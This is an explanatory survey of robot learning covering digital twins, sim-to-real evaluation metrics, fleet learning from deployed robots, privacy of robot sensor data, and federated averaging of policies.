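People are the hardest thing to include in a digital twin. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulators usually reduce them to simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and that a policy could exploit those assumptions. At the packing bench, a simulated co-worker might always wait until both arms have stopped, so training would not teach the policy to slow down near people. A real co-worker may reach in to straighten a cardboard insert while the arms are moving.

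A wrong assumption about pedestrians contributed to a death in 2018, when an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automated driving system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The assumption was in the driving system rather than a digital twin, but a twin whose pedestrians all used crosswalks would not have exposed it.

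### Policies that exploit the simulator

A physics engine can lead training to reward false successes, as generated video can. If a simulated gripper can push a phone through the side of the box, training may well settle on that as the fastest way to pack. *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting overestimate of performance "simulation-optimization-bias".

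In an extreme case from Singh's audit, policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the rebuilt networks where they were trained. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator. The networks had learned from 10,000 recorded moments of walking, none of which included a fall. Training then led the policies into states far from those recordings, where the predictions were wrong but the reward was good. Singh used no physical robot, so the evidence shows a gap between two simulators, and the size of the gap on hardware is unknown.

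Making the network's predictions more accurate did not reliably produce working policies. Singh took the network released by the original developers, in which policies had learned to walk, and trained it further on data from the physics simulator. All 18 adjusted versions predicted the simulator's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Running a policy already known to walk inside each version, to see whether it still walked, was a more useful check. However, a team building its first simulator may have no such policy, and all the versions Singh ranked came from the same original network.

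One common safeguard runs five predictors and deducts reward when their predictions differ. In one of Singh's simulators, the deduction exceeded any reward the robot could earn by walking. The policy learned to end each episode immediately, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to one over 2,000 training updates. Singh attributes part of this to design mistakes in that simulator, but the result shows that a policy can also exploit a safeguard.

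### When the real site changes

A twin can also become inaccurate when the physical setup changes but the software doesn't. Hickok (2026) notes in *SO-101 Bench* that at one site with many SO-101s, a type of 3D-printed robot arm, a camera went out of alignment and the test objects wore down during an evaluation. Robots' joints also loosen and their stiffness changes as they wear, and simulators rarely include these changes.

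*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Van and colleagues, Queen's University Belfast, October 2026) describes a twin that follows such changes while the robot works. An xArm5 robot arm has to reach a cube without touching the boxes in its way. A depth camera films the table, software finds the cube and the boxes, and the twin places them at the same positions in a physics simulator.

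The virtual arm runs one episode (one or two seconds) ahead of the real arm. If it reaches the cube without a collision, the system sends its movements to the real arm. If it fails, the system updates the twin from the camera and resumes training there, and the real arm doesn't move until the new policy succeeds in the twin. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset can help by guiding the virtual arm around the obstacle. Since data travels automatically in both directions, this is a digital twin in the strict sense.

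The team then made changes that caused the old policy to fail. It collided when the obstacle was larger, and it succeeded in 0 of 100 episodes in three further scenes created only in the twin. Retraining took about two hours and 150,000 steps, roughly 15% of the original training. The team compared reinforcement learning alone with two ways of adding demonstrations. The simpler one adds a penalty when the policy departs from the demonstrator's actions. In the team's own method, a second policy copies the demonstrations and the main policy benefits from them only indirectly, so it can still improve on them.

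| Change | Reinforcement learning alone | Penalty for departing from demonstrations | Separate policy for demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger obstacle | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Added pillar | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| Tall box | 17% | 100% | 17% |
| Moved target | 67% | 33% | 67% |

Each figure is the mean success rate over six training runs with complete demonstrations. No method was best in every case, but the team's method had its clearest advantage when demonstrations were poor. When the person guided the arm past the larger obstacle but stopped short of the cube, the team's method still had a success rate of 83–100%, depending on the version, compared with 0–17% for two methods that penalise departures.

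All of these success rates come from the twin. The evidence from the physical arm is a video from before and after retraining with the larger obstacle. The system also relies on the scene staying almost still between the simulated run and the real one. A hand that enters the workspace in those two seconds could be in the path of a movement the twin has just approved. Sun, Van and colleagues leave moving obstacles and detecting contact with co-workers to future work.

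### How well a simulated score predicts a real one

Developers also use twins to compare policies before trying them on a robot. To check whether that works, researchers run several policies in both places and measure how well the scores agree. If policy i scores Rᵢ on the robot and Sᵢ in simulation, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)²]

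Pearson correlation equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the policies' ranks.

Mean maximum rank violation measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, researchers look at every other policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real difference in score. They then average these values over all N policies:

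MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · wrong(i, j)

where wrong(i, j) is 1 if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Zero is a perfect result.

Suppose three packing policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 40% of real attempts, and in 90%, 95% and 60% of simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated success rates is 0.93. The simulator swaps the top two policies, whose real success rates differ by 10 percentage points, so the rank violation averaged over the three policies is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. Both the correlation and the rank violation look good, although the simulator overestimated the success rates by 10 to 25 percentage points.

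Several recent studies report good agreement between simulated and real results. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) and *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt real scenes as twins, while *RoboWorld* (2026) used a learned world model instead of a physics engine. But *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested three existing simulators against the same real trials and got much less consistent results.

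| Study | Policies, tasks and real trials | Agreement with the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 4 policies, 6 scenes, 20 real trials per policy in each scene | r = 0.90 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 policies, 9 tasks, 1,115 real trials | r = 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79; rank violation 0.128, 0.060 and 0.030 |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | 5 types of policy, 7 tasks | r = 0.91; rank violation 0.018 |
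| *RoboWorld* | 8 policies, compared with a public leaderboard of real-robot results | r = 0.99 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 4 training methods, 4 tasks | r = 0.89; rank violation 0.06 |
| Hickok | 5 policies; 45 real trials for each of two leading ones | Spearman 1.00; rank violation 0 |

These figures depend heavily on the procedure. Jain and colleagues got a correlation of 0.90 after briefly training the policies on about 350 simulated demonstrations to adjust them to the simulator's images. Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same kind of test without that adjustment and found a correlation below 0.32 for PolaRiS, compared with 0.91 for their own system. Results also vary within a single simulator. One simulator in *A Practical Recipe* had a correlation of 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions, but only 0.24 when they changed the lighting or blurred the images.

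A digital twin can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. Hickok's twin put all five policies in the right order but overestimated their success by 9 to 31 percentage points. The ranking is good enough for choosing the best policy, but the success estimates are not good enough for deciding whether that policy is safe to use. Even the ranking is uncertain with only five policies, since the 95% interval for the rank violation runs from 0 to 0.169.

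Simulators can also make a policy look worse than it is. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which a robot correctly placed a can in a basket and the can then shot out. The physics engine had calculated an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket's thin wall, although the two were not touching. It corrected the overlap in a single step, which raised the can's speed from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, and the test was recorded as a failure. For one policy, 40 of 44 failures on five container tasks involved a jump of this kind. After the researchers repaired the engine, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. A robot trained in the faulty engine could learn to avoid a good way of placing objects.

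### Simulation as evidence of safety

All these measures use average scores, so they are poor at detecting rare dangers. Dropping a phone and striking a worker's hand each count as one failed attempt in a plain success rate. Suppose the packing robot hits someone once in 100,000 attempts. If 200 robots each pack one phone a minute through an eight-hour shift, that is about one injury a day. But 1,115 real trials, as many as in *A Practical Recipe*, would have only about a 1% chance of including such an event, so the danger would have almost no effect on the correlation.

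Running millions of simulated attempts helps only if the twin includes what causes the injury. If no simulated worker ever reaches towards the box, even ten million attempts won't show a hand being injured.

Developers can miss a twin's errors when they use the same twin to train a policy and to approve it. In the earlier sliding example, the policy trained with the wrong friction value would pass every test in that twin, even though its pushes fall short on the real bench. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it selects behaviour that suits the twin's errors. The Belfast system has this weakness because it uses one twin both to retrain the policy and to decide whether the real arm may move. In TwinBridge, Sun and colleagues used one twin to produce both a starting policy and the reward estimates for real practice, so a wrong contact model could affect both.

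An independent simulator catches some of these errors. Singh found the falls only by moving the policies to a different simulator. Zhou, Wu and colleagues put the can in 300 resting positions in the basket, and it was thrown out in 91% of them in one physics engine and 5% in another. The second simulator should use a different physics engine and separate measurements of the site. Both simulators may still leave out the same thing, such as a worker reaching in, so developers also need to test on real robots.

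Supporters of simulation reply, with good reason, that dangerous cases can be tested in large numbers only in a simulator. Nobody can send thousands of people into the path of a moving robot to see whether it stops. Voogd and colleagues make a similar argument about training self-driving cars. They say that practising with a physical car in real traffic is illegal and that recordings of human driving lack the critical situations, while a simulator can generate many of them cheaply.

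A digital twin can help engineers find dangers. If a simulated arm hits a simulated worker, they have a specific case to examine and can recreate it at the bench with a padded dummy. A run without collisions is much weaker evidence that the real robot is safe, because the result depends on whether the twin included the right people, movements and physics.

Engineers can strengthen that evidence by checking whether policies fail in the twin for the same reasons as on the robot. *A Practical Recipe* measured which changes reduced policies' performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by moved objects, reworded instructions and altered images. Only one of the three simulators reproduced that order, and it was also the best at ranking the policies. For the packing robot, engineers could run a similar check using recorded near misses. If the twin can't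 reproduce the moments when an arm almost touched a worker, engineers would have little reason to trust its prediction of how often an arm will hit one.

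## Pooling the experience of many robots into one policy

Robots at work will sooner or later encounter things that a digital twin can leave out, such as a tangled cable or a worker's hand. In fleet learning, the robots record these encounters, and a central program called the learner retrains the shared policy on the recordings and sends the updated policy back to the robots.

A recording of a failed attempt doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, so the learner needs some way to tell which actions are worth repeating. Of three systems from 2026, one gets this information from people who take over when a robot is about to fail, another from a reward for finishing the task, and the third from the robots' own successful attempts. All three used robots made by AgiBot, so most of the evidence below comes from one manufacturer's machines.

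### Few people, many robots

According to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), Elon Musk popularised the term "fleet learning" in 2016, in press releases about Tesla's Autopilot. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal account of fleets that learn from human help. In its model, N robots run the same policy in separate places, and M people can help them over the internet, with M much smaller than N. The robots work independently, unlike those in a swarm, which coordinate on a common job.

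Each person can help only one robot at a time. An intervention produces training data. Resetting a stuck robot, for example one whose phone has fallen on the floor, produces none. An allocation rule decides at every moment who helps which robot. The best rule is the one with the highest expected return on human effort:

ROHE = (M / N) · (total reward of all robots) / (1 + total human time)

The reward could be one point for each packed phone. The factor M/N adjusts for the numbers of people and robots, and the 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps. Suppose 200 robots and ten people pack 80,000 phones in a shift with 4,000 minutes of help. The return is 0.05 × 80,000 / 4,001, or about 1.0. If they pack 84,000 phones with 2,000 minutes of help under a better rule, the return is about 2.1.

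Fleet-DAgger is a family of rules for deciding which robot gets human help next. The software gives every robot a priority score and sends the next free person to the robot with the highest score. In Hoque and colleagues' version, stuck robots come first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck. To measure uncertainty, the software trains several networks on different parts of the data and checks how much their proposed movements differ. Early in training, the rule ignores stuck robots because a robot with a poor policy would soon get stuck again, and people's time is better spent teaching the policy.

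In simulations where ten trained programs supervised 100 robots, this rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. When two people helped four real robot arms push blocks, the rule had only a small advantage. Hoque and colleagues suggest that one reason is the variety of human choices. If a person sometimes pushes a block left first and sometimes forward first, and both work, the policy becomes uncertain in situations where it needs no help.

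The model also assumes that people always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. A real operator has to find out which cable is stuck after connecting to a robot, so a real fleet would probably need more human time than the model predicts.

### Learning from human corrections

In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one VLA on corrections recorded on ten two-armed robots while the robots kept working. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. The learner combined the corrections with other fleet recordings and older demonstrations. It published a new version of the model every 25 training steps, and the robots typically received it within seconds or tens of seconds.

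A shared policy can get worse at one task while it improves at another. To reduce that risk, the learner trained equally on every task. Within each task, between 20% and 80% of the examples came from the fleet's new recordings, and the share was higher when the policy fitted those recordings badly.

After three hours, the policy succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts, depending on the group of tasks. In a separate test on groceries, Pan and colleagues measured how long fleets of different sizes took to reach 80% success.

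| Robots | Time to reach 80% success | Total robot time | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 minutes | 2.9 hours | 80.5% |
| 2 | 127 minutes | 4.2 hours | 88.7% |
| 4 | 72 minutes | 4.8 hours | 92.5% |

Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, although Pan and colleagues call this speed-up approximately linear. The larger fleet also produced a better policy in the same three hours, perhaps because its recordings were more varied and the policy was less likely to adapt to the quirks of a single workstation.

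The method still needs people to watch the robots and take over in time, which becomes harder as the fleet grows. A later project on AgiBot robots found signs of this limit. In a stool assembly task, policies trained on human corrections succeeded in 80.0% of attempts with either four or eight robots, but 63.3% with 16.

### Learning from success and failure

When an attempt fails before anyone steps in, there is no correction to learn from. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning so that the policy could learn from such attempts too. Sixteen robots shared one VLA for eight tasks. Four were kinds of grocery restocking. The other four, brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, typically took three to five minutes each. A robot received a reward of 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise.

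A single reward after several minutes doesn't show which movements mattered. The system therefore trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how likely success is after a given movement. The critic learns backwards from the end of the task. Moments just before a success get a high estimate first, followed by the moments that led up to them. Training then moves the policy towards this target:

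π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Here s is what the robot senses and its instruction, and a is a short sequence of movements. π₀ is the policy learned from demonstrations, Q is the critic's estimate, and λ controls how far the target policy can differ from π₀. Suppose π₀ uses two ways of gripping a phone equally often, and the critic rates them 0.9 and 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the target policy uses the first grip about seven times as often as the second. If π₀ would never make a movement, the target policy won't make it either.

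The same movement can lead to different results on different robots, so a single estimate of its value may hide a technique that succeeds only occasionally but can be repeated. The system therefore predicts a range of values and learns from one near the upper end, or from a more cautious one when the range is wide. This raised the average score on the four long tasks to 91%, compared with 78% for a critic that predicted a single value.

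Before the fleet practice, Wang and colleagues trained the policy on 652.5 hours of recordings, including 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. Four hours of fleet practice then added about 60 robot-hours. The policy's average score was 76% after imitation of demonstrations alone, 88% after reinforcement learning on the older recordings, and 95% after practice with the fleet.

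The 95% is based on successful attempts for groceries and on partial credit for the long tasks, so it is not the share of tasks that the robots completed. In the long tasks, each step earns 1 point if the robot completes it well, half a point if the robot needs one retry or makes a minor mistake, and nothing if the robot fails. A robot that does everything except serve the tea can still score well. If a task had six steps and each succeeded independently 91% of the time, the robot would complete the whole task in 57% of attempts.

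Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety, so a robot gets the same reward for making a pot of tea whether or not it swings hot water past someone's arm.

### Learning from the robots' own successes

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted a fleet to keep improving without new demonstrations or corrections. They call their approach Collective Experience Learning. In one of its five tasks, packing a phone, the robot had to put a manual, cable, charger, phone case and phone into a box and close the lid, which took two to three minutes.

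People still taught the starting policy for each task, first with demonstrations and then with corrections. For phone packing, the recordings from the correction stage included 978 successful episodes, and people were in control for 58% of the recorded frames. The robots then worked on their own, and an operator marked each episode as a success or a failure.

When training on these recordings, the system uses failures to find the parts of successful episodes that deserve more practice. Training on all successful episodes equally would be simpler, but most of a successful packing episode shows steps that the policy already does well.

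Suppose a robot tries to put the lid on a box, the lid topples over, and the operator marks a failure. The software takes up to three seconds of the recording. This clip ends a third of a second before the episode stopped, because the last frames may show only what happened after the mistake. The software describes each frame using the robot's joint positions and features from the camera images.

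The software then searches the fleet's successful episodes for stretches that look similar. Two robots rarely move at exactly the same speed, so it allows the successful stretch to be up to about twice as long as the failed one, as long as the frames match in the same order. The mismatch between the two is

c = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ(failure) − z_p(i)(success)‖

where M is the number of frames in the failed clip, zᵢ describes frame i of that clip, and p(i) is the frame of the successful episode that the software pairs with it. The software chooses the pairing with the smallest total difference, keeps the best stretch from each of the ten closest episodes, and adds a second of recording before and after each one.

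Training examples in those stretches become more likely to be used again. Each example contains about one second of movement and has a weight that changes after every search:

new weight = 0.88 · old weight + share of the example inside the retrieved stretch

An example's weight rises from 0.5 to 1.44 if the example lies entirely inside a retrieved stretch, and drops from 0.5 to 0.44 if it lies outside. The learner picks examples in proportion to their weights, so it now uses the example inside about three times as often as the one outside. If the next ten searches don't find the inside example again, its weight falls to 0.40, less than the 0.5 that a new recording gets. Repeated failures at the lid therefore keep lid-closing examples in heavy use, but the policy never imitates the failed movements.

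Yu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which a task has several stages and the robot must complete all of them. If stage k fails with probability φₖ, the chance of overall success is

J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₙ)

In this model, the immediate benefit of training on one successful example from stage k is proportional to φₖ². An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore gives 16 times the benefit of one from a stage that fails 5% of the time. The calculation assumes that training on one stage doesn't affect the others, which is unlikely to be exactly true if all the stages share a neural network.

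The search can also miss the cause of a failure, because it looks only at the end of the episode and the cause may lie much earlier. If a robot lays a cable crookedly and the lid fails to close a minute later, the search will probably find examples of closing lids instead of placing cables. The method also depends on some robot having succeeded. If no robot in the fleet can handle a new type of cable, there will be no successful recording to copy, and people will have to demonstrate the task again.

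### Results from up to 96 robots

Yu and colleagues tested the policies on two robots that had supplied no training data. Each robot made 60 attempts per task without help, for a total of 120.

| Task | Robots used in training | Success before fleet practice | Success afterwards | People controlling the robot remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
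| Plug in a charger and put a phone in place | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assemble a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Pack a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The policies also did better than the six people who controlled the robots remotely, but those people varied widely in skill. At phone packing, the best two succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the worst in 5. The comparison doesn't show how well people would do with their own hands.

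The held-out robots were the same model as the training robots, so the test shows that the policy works on other units of that model but gives little evidence about other kinds of robot. The policy succeeded in 118 of 120 phone-packing attempts, or 98.3%, with a 95% interval from about 94% to 99.5%. Even at 98.3%, a robot that took three minutes per box would fail two or three times in an eight-hour shift.

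Small fleets did much worse. In phone packing, fleet practice with four or eight robots left the policy below its starting level of 79.2%.

| Robots used in training | Success at phone packing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Training with eight robots also reduced success in stool assembly, from 81.7% to 75.0%. Each rate comes from only 120 attempts, so either of the drops with eight robots could be due to chance. The drop to 50.8% with four robots is too large to be due to chance, as is a drop from 60.0% to 40.0% when two robots practised the charger task. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures.

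Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots produced far more data than four. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more recordings. Four robots recording for several weeks might produce an equally good policy, or the policy might fit their four benches too closely.

With 16 robots, phone packing reached 86.7% when the learner searched for similar successes and 64.2% when it used all successful recordings equally. The second result is 15 percentage points below the starting policy, so copying all its successes equally made the policy worse. In the simplified mathematical model, this kind of copying always helps, but that result covers only one small update on fresh data from the current policy. The real learner made many updates and also used older recordings.

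The method was sensitive to other choices too. Without the extra second of recording on either side of each stretch, success fell to 57.5%. When old weights faded faster, with a factor of 0.80 instead of 0.88, success was 70.8%. A developer applying the method to a new task may therefore need several training runs to find good settings, and a bad setting can damage a policy that already worked fairly well.

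### Old policy versions and late actions

Robots in a fleet don't all change to a new policy at the same moment. In Wang and colleagues' system, the median delay was 41 seconds for a finished episode to reach the learner and 38 seconds for a new policy to reach a robot. Robots kept working during these delays, so the learner always received some actions from earlier versions of the policy. SOP's robots changed versions only at safe points, such as between episodes, to avoid mixing two policies in one recording.

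More frequent updates don't necessarily help. In phone-packing tests with 16 robots, Yu and colleagues got the highest success rate, 86.7%, by sending out a new policy every 500 training steps. The rate was 75.0% with updates every 100 steps and 80.0% with updates every 1,500. They suggest that long intervals leave the robots with an outdated policy, while very short ones may produce too little experience with each version. The difference between 80.0% and 86.7% could be chance, so the evidence against rare updates is weaker than the evidence against very frequent ones.

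Their robots used a policy stored on cloud servers rather than on board. Each robot sent camera images to the servers over a dedicated connection and received instructions for about a second of movement in return. Developers can update such a fleet by changing the policy on a few servers, but the robots depend on the connection for every new set of movements.

This arrangement can also produce stale actions. Suppose a robot's control program crashes while waiting for a reply. An operator resets the bench, a new program starts, and then the movement calculated for the old scene arrives. Without triggering an error message, the robot could move its arm as if the half-packed box were still there, or the system could record the movement with the wrong image and send that pair to the learner.

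To prevent this, the system labels every request with the identity of the program that sent it. A replacement program has a new identity and discards replies meant for its predecessor. The system also throws away the unfinished episode and starts again after the reset.

Large fleets need such precautions because crashes and other faults are common. On one day, the 96 robots worked for almost seven hours and completed 9,834 episodes. A fault interrupted at least one robot every 22 minutes on average, but the others carried on, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults. Yu and colleagues estimate that the fleet would have completed only a third as many episodes if every update had waited for all the robots to finish an episode.

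### The work left for people

The last stage of training still requires a lot of human work, even without demonstrations and corrections. During the 96-robot run, operators reset the benches, marked each episode as a success or failure, and watched for danger. The fleet finished about 24 episodes a minute, so the operators together had to judge one about every two and a half seconds.

Those judgements affect what every robot learns. If an operator marks a badly packed box as a success, the learner treats the robot's movements as a good example and may use that example more often after later failures. A success label also covers only what the operator checks. A robot might close the box correctly after brushing against someone's sleeve, and the policy would then learn from both movements. This is one way a fleet can feed its own mistakes back into its training data.

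Software that recognises success could take over some of this work, and robots could learn to reset simple tasks themselves. Safety supervision is harder to automate because the policy and its cameras may miss the danger. In the Fleet-DAgger model, robots request help when they are uncertain or at risk, so a robot that makes a mistake with high confidence may not request it.

### How much is deployment data worth?

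Companies often describe fleet learning as a flywheel in which more robots produce more data, which improves the policy and makes it worthwhile to deploy more robots. The blog post *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that this works for only a few kinds of robot. A customer usually needs a success rate of at least 97%, and often 99.9%. The easiest way to reach that rate is to restrict the task, with the same parts in the same places every time, but a robot in that setting seldom encounters anything new.

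Failures also become rarer as the policy improves. The 96 robots completed 9,834 episodes in a day. At that volume, a policy with a 79.2% success rate would fail about 2,000 times a day, one at 98.3% about 170 times, and one at 99.9% about ten times. Each failure is only one example of a problem, and the learner may need many examples to fix it. The blog post mentions a nut-fitting robot from Xiaomi that took about four months to improve from 90.2% to 98%.

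By contrast, AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), a company post about the 16-robot system, argues that failed attempts, partial progress and recoveries are valuable too, and that developers would struggle to collect such varied experience in advance. Homes and shops differ in ways a laboratory doesn't reproduce, such as a higher counter or a transparent cocktail shaker.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from SOP, where recordings of the policy's own mistakes were far more useful than further examples of people doing the job well. Pan and colleagues took a policy trained on half of their original data and added 80 hours of new human demonstrations, which raised its success at restocking groceries from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of fleet practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. If all four robots in that part of the study took part, this was at most 12 robot-hours.

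However, that policy still failed more than 40% of the time, so useful mistakes were easy to find. The other two systems also started with policies that had clear weaknesses, and their developers chose the tasks and had staff for corrections, labelling or resets. A paying customer would probably not accept a packing robot that spoils one box in five while it learns. None of the three studies measured how much a policy improves once it is good enough to sell.

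A much larger fleet could make up for the shortage of failures. At the same pace and with a success rate of 99.9%, 10,000 robots would produce about 1,000 failures a day. Recordings of these failures could help make phone packing extremely reliable, especially if the failures have many different causes. They would be much less useful for teaching a robot to fold laundry. For that, the blog post recommends either staff who invent new tasks for robots to practise or places where new situations arise naturally.

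It gives homes as the clearest example of such a place, and self-driving as a rare case where one task is valuable enough to justify collecting data almost without limit. Homes and public streets are also full of people who haven't agreed to supply training data. All three systems send camera recordings to a central learner, whereas federated learning would keep the recordings where the robots made them.

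## Robot data from homes and workplaces, and learning without collecting it

The recordings that a fleet sends to its central learner also include people. A packing robot's cameras film the worker who refills the tray, and a home robot films the family, their visitors and whatever is lying on the kitchen table. The robot needs much of this to do its job, since it can't avoid a hand it can't see. The accompanying table covers the main kinds of data, though few robots have every kind of sensor.

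| What a robot may record | What it can reveal | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Faces, children, letters, computer screens | Remote operators, people who label episodes, engineers |
| Sound | Private conversations, instructions | Remote operators, suppliers of speech software |
| Maps and routes | The layout of a home or factory, and when rooms are empty | The maker, its cloud supplier |
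| People's positions and movements | A worker's pace and breaks, or a limp | The employer, the maker |
| A remote operator's commands | The operator's speed, skill and mistakes | The operator's employer, whoever trains the policy |

A single robot usually depends on several companies. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describe a typical arrangement in which a manufacturer builds the body, another company supplies the model, a cloud platform runs it, and an integrator installs the robot at the customer's site. Each company has part of the information, and possibly none understands the whole system. The lawyers advise companies to find out who decides what the data is for and who can update or stop the robot remotely.

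A security fault can also give strangers access to robot data. In early 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He extracted the digital token that proved he owned it, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports. He could access live video, sound, cleaning routes and floor plans. According to DroneXL (2026), the server that relayed messages checked who was connecting but did not limit whose messages they could read. DJI fixed that flaw with automatic updates on 8 and 10 February, but at least one other vulnerability remained a week later.

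### What people agree to

1X opened pre-orders for NEO, its humanoid home robot, in October 2025. NEO could then do only very simple tasks alone, such as opening a door, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. For longer chores, an owner could book a session in which a 1X employee in California steered the robot and had access to its cameras and microphones.

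TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's published answers about training its NEO robot. 1X says it uses data from "real world tasks" to build NEO's basic intelligence and improve its abilities and safety. It promises that "we do not use this data to build a profile of you" and that it doesn't sell the data. Owners who don't want to help improve NEO "can always opt out".

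The Jerusalem Post described stricter conditions, under which 1X would ask everyone who pre-ordered to agree that operators could look into their home to collect training data. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said 1X couldn't improve the product without that data. Owners would choose in an app when an operator could take over, and could blur people or set no-go zones.

The two accounts are consistent if the opt-out applies only to training. In that case, an owner who opted out would still have an operator looking around the kitchen during a booked session. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, doesn't settle this, because it covers the website, orders and customer contacts and mentions neither the robot's cameras nor the training of its control policy. It also states that 1X doesn't knowingly collect personal information from children, which would be difficult to ensure with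 a robot in a family home.

A babysitter or a plumber gets none of these choices. Blurring protects them only if the owner turns it on.

At work, the supplier and the employer usually settle the terms in a contract that the people being filmed never sign. Ambi Robotics' training images, for example, came from working warehouses. A camera above a parcel sorter records mostly boxes, but their labels may show names and addresses. The packing robot's cameras film the same few workers all day, so the recordings could show how fast each worker refills a tray, even if nobody bought the robot for that purpose.

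### Averaging what the robots learn

Federated learning is an attempt to improve the shared policy without collecting these recordings. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017. A server sends every robot the current policy. Each robot trains its copy on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to robots with more data, and sends out the new policy:

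w(new) = w(old) + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here w is the list of parameters, Δₖ is the change made on robot k, nₖ is the amount of training data on that robot, and n is the total. Suppose three packing robots each train on their own episodes, and one parameter starts at 1.00.

| Robot | Episodes | Share of the data | Change on the robot | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
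| B | 300 | 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.0 | | +0.05 |

The weighted average sets the parameter to 1.05, compared with 1.13 for an equal average. Robot C may have an unusual kind of box at its bench, and the weighting gives that box little influence on the shared policy.

The average is weighted because, if each robot takes a single training step on all its data, the weighted average is exactly the step a central learner would have taken on the pooled recordings. In practice, robots take many steps between exchanges to reduce communication, and the average no longer equals the central learner's result. Each copy of the model increasingly fits the data from its own bench, and the average may not work very well at any bench.

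Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, estimate that sending trained policies takes megabytes of traffic a day, compared with terabytes for raw recordings. That holds for small networks, but a VLA with three billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 6 gigabytes, and a robot would have to send that much in every round unless it trained only a small part of the network. Training a policy also takes far more memory than running it. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 48 gigabytes for this model, before counting camera images. Many robots can run only a compressed policy, so a factory would probably need a separate training computer on site.

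Someone also has to judge the robots' attempts. If the recordings stay where they were made, people on site have to do this, and each robot can search only its own successes for useful examples, not the whole fleet's, as was possible in the 96-robot experiment.

### Merging policies that trained apart

Federated averaging begins every round with the same policy on every robot. If the robots have trained separately from the start, a simple average of their policies can wipe out what they learned, even when they all learned the same thing.

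A tiny network shows why. It moves a gripper sideways to line up with a phone that is x centimetres to the right, or to the left if x is negative, so the correct output is x. It has two units, the small calculating elements of a neural network. One responds when the phone is on the right and the other when it is on the left. Two robots have learned this with their units in opposite orders:

Robot A: 1 · max(0, 1·x) + (−1) · max(0, −1·x) = x

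Robot B: (−1) · max(0, −1·x) + 1 · max(0, 1·x) = x

Average: 0 · max(0, 0·x) + 0 · max(0, 0·x) = 0

Both robots line up perfectly, but the averaged policy never moves the gripper. The units in a ten-unit layer can be arranged in about 3.6 million equivalent orders, so two networks trained separately are very unlikely to have their units in the same order by chance.

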